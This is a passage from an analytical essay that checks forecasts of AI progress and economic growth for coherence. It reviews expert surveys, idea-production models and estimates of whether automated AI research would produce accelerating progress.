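Asking related questions together can prevent many inconsistencies. Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence almost disappeared in one model, GPT-OSS-120B, when they asked it all 14 questions about a stock at once. A survey could similarly show people their scenario forecasts and overall forecast side by side, though some might then adjust the numbers to make them agree without reconsidering their views.

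### Coherent people with an incoherent average

Average forecasts can contradict each other, as the majority views of Ana, Ben and Carla do, even if every forecaster is coherent. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI research an 80 percent chance, and fast growth a 10 percent chance if it arrives. Another gives the AI a 10 percent chance, and fast growth an 80 percent chance if it arrives. Both give fast growth no chance without such AI, so each puts its overall probability at 8 percent. The average forecasts are then 45 percent for the AI, 45 percent for fast growth if it arrives, and 8 percent for fast growth overall, but the first two averages imply an overall probability of about 20 percent.

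On average, the two forecasters give a 45 percent probability to the AI, 45 percent to fast growth given the AI, and 8 percent to fast growth overall. The first two averages imply that the probability of fast growth is at least 20 percent. A bettor could therefore construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit, against the averages, but not against either forecaster's own probabilities.

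Averaging the conditional probabilities with equal weights causes the contradiction. The auditor should instead average the probabilities that both events happen, which gives 8 percent, and divide that by the average probability of the AI. The result is an 18 percent chance of fast growth given the AI, which removes the contradiction. This method gives more weight to forecasters who think the condition is likely. Karger and colleagues weight forecasters the same way when they pool distributions for the rapid scenario.

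Median probabilities can fail to sum to 100 percent. The economists' average probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress sum to 100 percent, but their medians are 38.3, 50 and 10 percent, which sum to 98.3. The survey's main results are also medians taken separately for each percentile, so the 10th and 90th percentiles for a scenario may come from different people.

### What the probability rules cannot detect

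A forecaster can easily be coherent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50 percent to every question passes several of their checks, including the one for weighted averages.

A more serious problem for AI forecasts is that the rules take each conditional probability as given. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI research by 2030 a 40 percent chance. With that AI, the forecaster puts the chance of economic growth above 10 percent by 2035 at 5 percent, and without it at 1 percent. The overall probability of such growth should be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, or 2.6 percent. If the forecaster says 2.6 percent, no bettor can guarantee a profit. But the 5 percent may come from a growth model with exogenous research effort, which leaves out research done by the AI. To find that omission, the auditor has to ask how much faster research would go with the AI.

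## Expert surveys that asked about both AI progress and growth

Few surveys have asked the same people both what AI will be able to do and how fast the economy will grow. The most detailed, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering took about eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

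The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than the invited group as a whole, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This weighting lowers the survey's best-known number, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

### What the scenarios specify

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030:

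- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of all one-day freelance programming jobs. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but more slowly than most people.
- In the moderate scenario, automated labs with human assistants make rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion components. AI drafts novels that mainstream publishers could release after normal editing, and robo-taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
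- In the rapid scenario, AI researchers create game-changing technologies, such as bespoke cancer cures. AI agents run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive would, and a robot can fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

An AI system counts as having an ability only if it is roughly as reliable as a 2025 professional and its computing costs no more than the professional would earn in the same time. Together with the tasks and the date, these rules give an auditor most of the necessary information, but not the number of AI workers. At the cost limit, a firm saves nothing by switching from a person to an AI, so the economic gain would come mainly from having more workers. Two economists could both have answered the rapid-scenario questions sensibly but given very different growth rates because one pictured a few thousand AI researchers and the other a hundred million.

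Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice if, at the end of 2030, a panel of experts picked the one that best matched the world. They were also shown that an earlier group of experts had, on average, expected 22 percent of such a panel to choose the rapid scenario.

### What the four groups predicted

The scenario probabilities in this table are averages and the other figures are medians, all in percent. Figures in brackets assume rapid progress.

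| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 38.6 | 38.1 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Moderate progress | 47.4 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 41.0 |
| Rapid progress | 14.0 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 18.1 |
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5 (3.3) | 2.5 (3.7) | 2.5 (3.7) | 2.4 (3.5) |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5 (3.5) | 3.0 (5.3) | 2.5 (4.0) | 3.0 (4.5) |
| TFP growth, five years to 2030 | 1.2 (2.0) | 1.2 (1.9) | 1.0 (2.0) | 1.0 (2.0) |
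| TFP growth, five years to 2050 | 1.5 (2.5) | 1.7 (2.5) | 1.0 (2.2) | 1.3 (2.5) |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0 (59.3) | 61.3 (60.0) | 62.0 (59.0) | 62.0 (60.2) |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3 (55.0) | 59.7 (54.0) | 58.2 (54.6) | 60.0 (58.0) |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. According to Karger and colleagues, AI accounts for roughly half of the forecast fall to 55 percent, or about 10 million jobs, and demographics account for most of the rest.

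The economists were very unsure about growth under rapid progress. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.0 and 7.0 percent. Even 3.5 percent would be high by recent standards. Karger and colleagues note that the last ten-year period in which US growth averaged more than that was 1992 to 2001.

The economists' forecasts for productivity, labour force participation and output are roughly consistent. In the rapid scenario, they expect labour productivity to grow by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s and participation to fall from 59.3 to 55 percent over twenty years. If the adult population stayed the same size, that fall would shrink the labour force by about 0.4 percent a year. Output would then grow by about 3.6 percent a year, close to their forecast of 3.5 percent.

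### The economists pass the averaging test

The obvious suspicion is that the economists' overall forecast ignores their own scenarios. For 2025–2029, their median growth forecasts are 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. The weighted average is:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

That equals their overall median. Medians don't have to average exactly, so a small gap would have been harmless. The same calculation gives these results elsewhere in the survey:

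| Forecast | Average implied by the scenarios | Stated overall median |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, GDP growth 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Economists, TFP growth to 2030 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Economists, TFP growth to 2050 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Superforecasters, GDP growth 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, GDP growth 2025–2029 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, GDP growth 2045–2049 | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s have the largest gap, but it may not be an error. Their answers for rapid progress vary a lot, with a quarter of them at 10 percent or above, and group medians are least likely to average neatly when answers are that spread out. An auditor would need each expert's answers to tell whether the gap is an error.

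Karger and colleagues ran the spread test on individual answers. Their main text gives a failure rate of 11 to 21 percent for economists, but the table in their appendix shows 5.7 to 15.6 percent. For GDP growth, the failure rate was 7 percent for the earlier period and 15.6 percent for the later one. The curve-fitting may have caused some of those failures.

So the economists' overall forecast is about what their scenario forecasts imply. It is low partly because they thought rapid progress was unlikely. Even if they had expected 10 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the weighted average for 2025–2029 would have been only 3.4 percent. It is more puzzling that they expected growth to be only 1.3 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress in 2025–2029, and only 1.5 points higher in the late 2040s.

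### The growth periods don't line up with the scenarios

The 1.3 points for 2025–2029 are fairly easy to explain because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after that growth period ends. An economist could expect growth to explode from 2031 and still answer 3.3 percent.

Forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test, but the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, at least 15 years earlier. Someone who expects slow progress to 2030 might still expect AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2040. If they also think AI at that level would greatly raise growth, their growth forecast for the late 2040s should be high in every scenario. Yet the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s after slow progress is 2.0 percent, lower than growth today. They must think either that AI would stay limited for decades after a slow start or that very capable AI adds little to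 growth. Karger and colleagues didn't ask what AI would be able to do in 2050, so their data don't show which explanation is right.

### The reasons economists gave

Slow diffusion was the economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth, and the survey also asked them to forecast adoption. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. If AI doubled what people get done in those hours, output would rise from 1.24 times its level without AI in 2030 to 1.62 times in 2050, adding about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth over that period. The economists' growth forecast is therefore reasonable for a world in which AI assists people. But the rapid scenario also includes AI that works alone, and a measure of human working hours would miss its output.

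Many respondents wrote that AI requires so much investment in data centres and energy that much of the productivity gain would count as extra capital rather than as TFP. This is consistent with the forecasts for the rapid scenario, in which labour productivity grows 1.5 percentage points faster than TFP in the late 2040s.

Some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Others thought that rapid AI progress could reduce output through social unrest, war or many people leaving the workforce. Both are reasons to forecast a wider range of outcomes as well as a lower median, and the economists' ranges for the rapid scenario are wider.

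Karger and colleagues report that economists agreed AI's help with research had the most potential to raise growth. One called faster AI progress "a game changer" for innovation. But their median forecast for TFP growth in the rapid scenario is 2.0 percent for the late 2020s and 2.5 percent for the late 2040s, compared with an average of around 2 percent in the US after the Second World War. If research is the main channel, the economists don't seem to expect it to raise growth much.

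The survey's design may also have kept the forecasts low. The forecasting page prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Superforecasters cited historical trends more than any other reason for their GDP forecasts.

Another set of answers in the survey is harder to reconcile with such a small effect from AI. Karger and colleagues asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend about 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI development and speed up permits for data centres and power plants. The median economist expected it to add 0.3 points to annual growth by 2030, half the difference they expected between growth under moderate and slow AI progress. Yet the spending, about $120 billion a year, is a little over a quarter of what five large technology companies invested in 2025. To add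 that much growth purely by making rapid progress more likely, the project would have to shift about 23 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one. Some economists expected most of the benefit to come from looser permitting, so the answers don't contradict each other, but they suggest that respondents may have thought about the policy and the scenarios separately.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

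Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ mainly because people expect different AI, not because they disagree about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by combining the slow and moderate scenarios and dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
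|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between people about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. In the part that comes from disagreement between economists about growth in 2025–2029, differing views on AI's economic effects account for roughly fifty times as much variance as differing views on the probability of rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong.

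The calculation depends heavily on how much the scenarios matter to the people answering. The last row of the table is:

(average growth under rapid progress − average growth otherwise)² × variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress

For 2025–2029, the published shares imply that the two averages are only about one percentage point apart. The contribution of disagreement about AI depends on the square of that gap, so it is tiny however much people disagree. If the gap were about seven points and nothing else changed, disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects would matter equally. In a worked example from Karger and colleagues, where the gap is larger, one imaginary forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect around 2 percent growth otherwise.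 Their disagreement about AI accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and their disagreement about its effects for only 3 percent.

A few choices in the method also push the result towards economics:

- Economists who disagree about slow versus moderate progress disagree about AI, but the calculation counts this as disagreement within a scenario. This probably accounts for only a point or two of the 16.1 percent.
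- For the late 2040s, so does any disagreement about AI progress after 2030, which could be much larger.
- Karger and colleagues left out the distributions that failed the spread test. People tend to fail it when their scenarios are far apart, so the exclusions probably removed some of those who thought AI progress mattered most.
- Respondents may have imagined different AI under the same label. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

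Simpler comparisons still support Karger and colleagues' conclusion for the people they surveyed. AI experts and economists gave rapid progress similar probabilities, 16 and 14 percent, but the AI experts expected much faster growth from it in the late 2040s. About 23 percent of the economists predicted growth of at least 5 percent under rapid progress even for 2025–2029. This group expected labor force participation to fall to 46.6 percent by 2050 in that scenario, while the other economists expected 58 percent, so the first group apparently had in mind AI that replaces far more workers.

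Cunningham compared published forecasts, which cover a far wider range than the survey responses. According to AI Frontiers, the gap between the lowest and highest published forecasts grows to nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Few people who expect 30 percent growth seem to have answered the survey, and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the distributions. Cunningham could therefore be right about why the most extreme published forecasts differ, even if the surveyed economists disagree mostly about economics.

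### Other surveys that allow the same test

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys a group of experts every month. In February 2026 it included a shorter version of the same questions, and Karger and colleagues compare the results. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was again 2.5 percent. Given the main survey's scenario forecasts, moving ten points of probability from slow to rapid progress should add only about 0.13 points to growth, so the unchanged forecast is weak evidence that economists updated their views on AI but not on growth. The two surveys also had different respondents, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind.

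The panel's 51 computer scientists gave rapid AI progress a median probability of 15 percent, lower than the economists' 20 percent. Yet they expected growth of 5.0 percent in 2025–2029 if rapid progress happened, while the economists expected 3.0 percent. This combination is hard to explain if the two groups disagree mainly about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports an earlier wave of the panel, which covered AI's effect on AI research, as well as technology companies' valuations and hiring and the construction of very large data centres. An auditor could compare these answers with the same people's growth forecasts.

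The institute asked forecasters in its 2022 tournament on existential risks when they expected advanced AI and how likely they thought economic growth above 15 percent was. Together, the two answers limit the probability of such growth given advanced AI, which the forecaster may never have stated. Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and growth above 15 percent a 3 percent chance by the same date. Then the chance of such growth by 2100, given that the AI arrives by then, can't be more than 3 / 60, or 5 percent. That position is coherent but strong, and the forecaster should be able to say what would hold growth back.

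METR's August 2025 pilot asked more directly about the speed of AI progress. Its eight experts gave a 20 percent chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and its ten superforecasters gave 8 percent. With groups this small, one or two people could account for much of the difference. Participants also gave forecasts assuming several hypothetical results of AI capability tests, so an auditor can see how much their forecasts depend on AI capabilities.

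Karger and colleagues' survey has no comparable question about the speed of research. Its closest measure is TFP growth for the whole economy. If an economist predicts low TFP growth in the rapid scenario, the survey can't show whether they expect AI to add little research or to add a lot of research that produces few useful ideas.

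## Working out how much faster research should go

A forecaster who expects AI to do research should be able to say how much faster research will then go. Growth economists have a standard equation for this, which comes from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had predicted that growth would speed up as economies did more research, but the data from industrialised countries didn't show this. Jones's equation allows for ideas that get harder to find:

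new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research input, A is the existing level of technology, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ determines how much extra progress comes from extra research at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

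The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is 0.5, the growth rate they produce halves every time technology improves fourfold. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains that when β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant. If β is above 1, past discoveries make new ones harder.

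The same equation works for AI if A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

### Steady growth and the returns to research

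Technology grows at a constant rate only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. In terms of growth rates:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the long-run percentage growth in technology from one percent growth in research input. Dividing the growth rate of technology, A, by the growth rate of research input, R, gives an estimate of r. From 1948 to 2014, US TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, so r was about 0.27.

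The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. In his 2021 review, Jones reports that growth in US total factor productivity has been flat or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has risen enormously. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, but each doubling came to require 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

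If λ is 1, these data give a β of about 3 for the US economy and about 0.2 for chips, so r is roughly 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips. Chip research became far less productive, yet chips kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept adding researchers.

Dividing the growth rates is exact only when both are steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared this shortcut with better methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, grew by 55 percent a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent. Dividing the two rates gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the full equation to 255 measurements gave only about 0.83. The shortcut overstates r whenever progress is still slowing down towards its steady rate.

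They also found a more basic problem with the US data. Research input and TFP rose together so closely that 66 yearly observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. The data can't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research had no effect on TFP. Anyone who trusts the estimate of r therefore needs other reasons to believe that more researchers raise productivity. Good ones exist, but the figure of 0.3 is less certain than its frequent use suggests.

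The evidence for AI is even rougher. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year in pretraining, the main phase of training, and 3.5-fold or tenfold a year when other improvements are included. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. With research input growing 2.5-fold a year, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2, if efficiency grows threefold, and about 2.5 if it grows tenfold. Computing power has grown faster than staff, so counting it as a research input would lower both values of r.

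### When research input jumps but the forecast doesn't change

Suppose a forecaster expects algorithmic efficiency to triple every year and AI to equal human researchers in 2030. Research input then rises tenfold, but the forecaster still expects efficiency to triple every year afterwards.

Tenfold may be a cautious figure. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the computing power used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. They estimate that the world has perhaps hundreds of thousands of human AI researchers, most of whom don't work on the most advanced systems. But the first AI systems to do this research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only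 a few thousand people.

At the moment research input jumps, technology is still at its old level, so only the R^λ term changes. With λ = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Growth compounds within the year, so the auditor has to apply this factor to the continuous growth rate:

1. Tripling every year is a continuous rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.
2. Multiplying by 3.2 gives about 3.47.
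3. Efficiency therefore grows at a pace of e^3.47, or about 32-fold a year, at first.

The result depends heavily on λ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of how strongly research input affects the output of ideas. Most are between 0.1 and 0.5, and the highest is 0.85. The initial pace would be about sixfold a year with a λ of 0.2 and nearly 2,400-fold with a λ of 0.85. These estimates come from human research, and Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI researchers, who could share databases and copy each other directly.

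For the tripling to continue, at least one of these would have to be true:

- Extra research adds almost nothing. Even a 10 percent rise in the growth rate would require λ to be no more than about 0.04.
- Ideas suddenly become 3.2 times harder to find in 2030, just as the AI researchers arrive.
- Useful research input doesn't really rise tenfold, perhaps because human researchers leave or there is too little computing power for experiments.
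- The tenfold rise replaces growth in research input that would have happened anyway.

The last explanation is easy to miss. If r is 1.2, tripling every year already requires research input to grow 2.5-fold a year, which is tenfold every two and a half years. A forecaster might mean that AI supplies all of this growth from 2030 to mid-2032, while the labs stop hiring. The equation then gives the same tripling as the forecast. An auditor should therefore ask whether the forecaster means that research input will be ten times its 2030 level or ten times what it would have been without the AI.

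### How a one-time jump fades

Suppose the tenfold rise does come on top of the usual growth. Research input jumps in 2030 and then goes back to growing 2.5-fold a year. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.42, and the equation gives:

| Time since the jump | Annual pace of growth in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 7-fold |
| 2 years | 4.5-fold |
| 5 years | 3.3-fold |

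The pace falls because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Efficiency therefore rises about 12-fold during the first year, rather than the 32-fold that the initial pace would give. Growth eventually returns to tripling each year, but efficiency stays about 16 times higher than it would have been without the jump. Economists would call this permanent lead of two and a half years a level effect.

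If the labs also stopped adding people and chips after the jump, the pace would fall below tripling in about 18 months. So the forecaster could defend tripling in the late 2030s, but would still need to explain why 2031 looks like 2029 in the forecast.

### How better AI can keep adding research input

A one-time jump leaves out how AI research improves the AIs doing the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or better ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this feedback by holding computing power constant and making research labour proportional to the level of software.

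If research input is proportional to A, the growth equation becomes:

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is greater than β (r > 1), stays constant if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. If r is above 1, acceleration would therefore be self-sustaining, meaning AI progress would speed up even if human labour and computing power stayed fixed.

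The table continues the example from the 32-fold pace, with λ = 0.5. It shows how long efficiency would take to double at the pace reached after a given number of doublings.

| Doublings since 2030 | Doubling time if r = 1.2 | Doubling time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 days | 73 days |
| 5 | 55 days | 112 days |
| 10 | 41 days | 173 days |
| 20 | 23 days | 412 days |

Each doubling raises the growth rate by about 6 percent if r is 1.2 and lowers it by about 8 percent if r is 0.8. With r = 1.2, the equation reaches infinite efficiency after about three and a half years. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so r would have to fall before then. Eth and Davidson expect r to reach zero at the physical limits of what a fixed amount of hardware can do, but they see no reason why those limits should be just above human level.

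The original forecast is still too low if r is below 1. With r = 0.8, the pace takes about five years to fall back to tripling. By then efficiency has risen 10,000-fold, compared with 243-fold if it had tripled every year. A forecaster who rejects self-sustaining acceleration should still expect several years of unusually fast progress, unless research input rises much less than tenfold or λ is very low.

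The threshold of 1 assumes that research input rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition, in which the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

- the returns to research
- the percentage change in research effort when AI capabilities rise by one percent
- the percentage change in AI capabilities when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent.

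If doubling efficiency raised research input by only about 41 percent, the second and third quantities would multiply to 0.5, and r would have to exceed 2. The 2026 calibration puts the current loop below the threshold, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

The threshold also applies only to the feedback loop through research. An r of about 0.3 for the US economy doesn't rule out accelerating economic growth, because higher output can pay for more machines and AI workers.

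### Why full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". A feedback loop does follow from his premise, but it may not be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Eth and Davidson use a simple model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two copies. Later doublings take more papers because ideas get harder to find.

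| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Slowing: papers needed | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Slowing: months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating: papers needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating: months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With AI doing all the research, progress slows down if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the one before, and speeds up if it takes less than twice as many. In the accelerating case, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months.

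Full automation still matters a great deal because research input then no longer depends on the human workforce. Until then, people have to do some of the work, and a shortage of them can hold up the rest, however many AI systems are doing research. But the condition from Cunningham and colleagues depends on how strongly research responds to better AI, so acceleration could in principle begin before full automation, or never begin.

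Good might still be right about the outcome. In the example with r = 0.8, growth slows from the start, but a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency within five years could still make machines far more intelligent than humans. Someone who says there will be no intelligence explosion should say whether they mean that progress won't accelerate or that it won't go very far.

### Whether r exceeds one for AI software

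Eth and Davidson ask whether AI that fully automates AI research would cause self-sustaining acceleration through software alone. They define r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles, but the threshold is still 1. They count everything except computer hardware as software, including algorithms, training data and prompting methods.

Most of their estimates of r come from Erdil and colleagues:

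| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1, from its standard error |

Chess has by far the best data, and it is the only field with a central estimate below 1. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the overall rate of progress, and they measured research input by counting how many people published papers. They warn that with so little data they couldn't test whether the equation fits.

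Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these fields because it uses the same kind of technology as language models. They then adjust the estimates for progress that the data leave out. Improvements made after the main training phase, such as fine-tuning, could raise r by up to a factor of two. The data also mostly cover reductions in the computing power AI needs to do the same things. Much of the progress has been in AI doing new things, and including that might double r again. This gives them a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to 0.5 to 2 because computing power was growing rapidly during the historical progress, which allowed researchers to run more experiments.

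They give a 30 to 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate if hardware stayed fixed and society didn't intervene. That seems reasonable given how weak the evidence is. Each adjustment is a rough guess, about as large as the distance between the estimates and the threshold of 1, so we can't tell from the data whether r is above it.

There are several objections to an r above 1, besides the shortage of computing power for experiments:

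- **Easy ideas at each new scale:** in the past, every increase in computing power let researchers try algorithms that only work at that scale. With fixed hardware, this supply of fresh ideas would stop and diminishing returns could be much steeper than in the historical data. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this possibility.
- **Training time:** a new model can take months to train, however quickly AI researchers design it. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can also shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long. The labs would have to spend some of their efficiency gains on shorter runs, though, so progress would accelerate less.
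- **The measure of research input:** *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses data from AI labs instead of counting researchers across a whole field. Its growth figures imply an r of about 1 when staff and computing power both count as inputs. But AI would add only labour, and the post gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight, which cuts the effective returns about threefold, to well below 1.

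The last objection seems the most serious, because the estimates above leave computing power out of research input. The post proposes testing it with experiments, for example by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets.

Progress could still be fast even if the objections are right. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software initially takes a month to double and r is only 0.7. Software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which is perhaps half the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

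### Feedback through better chips and more chip factories

AI could also speed up its own progress by improving hardware. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) separates three feedback loops and estimates the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | What AI does | Forethought's view of r | Chance of acceleration |
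|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds chips and chip factories, using robots | Robustly above 1 | 80% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from evidence that r has recently been about 5 when all research inputs are counted. It assumes that human thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, which might double r to 6, but easy improvements will run out, so Forethought reduces it to 4. Some experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits, which may explain why the probability is only 65 percent when r is so far above the threshold.

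For chip production, r would be about 1 even if the robots never improved, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Better robots would raise r, while scarce raw materials would lower it. Forethought expects innovation to outweigh scarcity, as it has in the past.

When several loops operate together, their values of r add up. An AI that improved both software and chips could therefore accelerate progress even if neither loop was strong enough alone. Forethought gives a 75 percent chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and 90 percent from all three loops. If the software and chip-technology probabilities were independent, the chance that at least one loop was strong enough would already be 82.5 percent. The 75 percent is lower because the same fact could weaken both loops, such as extra intelligence being of little use in research.

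These probabilities are judgments from what Forethought calls a rough research note. They also don't cover how fast progress would be at first, because r determines only whether each doubling takes less time than the last. A chip factory takes years to build, so a forecaster could expect the production loop to accelerate but have little effect before 2035 without contradiction. Software can spread to existing chips almost immediately, so to defend unchanged progress in 2031, the forecaster would mainly have to explain why the software loop is weak.

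## Testing whether bottlenecks explain the missing acceleration

A forecaster can expect AI to match human researchers and still expect research to continue at its old pace, if something else that research needs is scarce. This might be a task that only people can do, computing power for experiments, or laboratory time. Each explanation implies a number, such as the share of research that AI can't speed up, and an auditor can check whether that number is plausible.

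### Work that AI can't speed up

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the number for tasks that stay slow. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI can do nine of those weeks' work instantly. The last week's work still takes a week, so the project goes at most ten times as fast. If AI makes the nine weeks' work only ten times as fast, the project goes about five times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who expects AI researchers but only a 10 percent speedup in research must believe that about 91 percent of the work will stay as slow as before.

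Very large speed-ups leave almost no room for slow tasks. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, assumes that a superhuman AI researcher would make progress 25 times as fast and a superintelligent one 250 times. Under Amdahl's law, no more than 4 percent of the work could stay at its original speed in the first case and 0.4 percent in the second. The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* considers this implausible because AI research involves so many different activities. The AI 2027 team had argued that AI could also choose better experiments. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, choosing much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress.

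The post's author replied that better choices can't make up for every slow activity, but later agreed in the comments that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the scenario's milestones. Those milestones were meant to describe an AI that can do everything a lab's researchers and engineers do to improve AI. A forecaster who predicts that kind of AI can't also explain the missing acceleration by citing tasks that only people can do.

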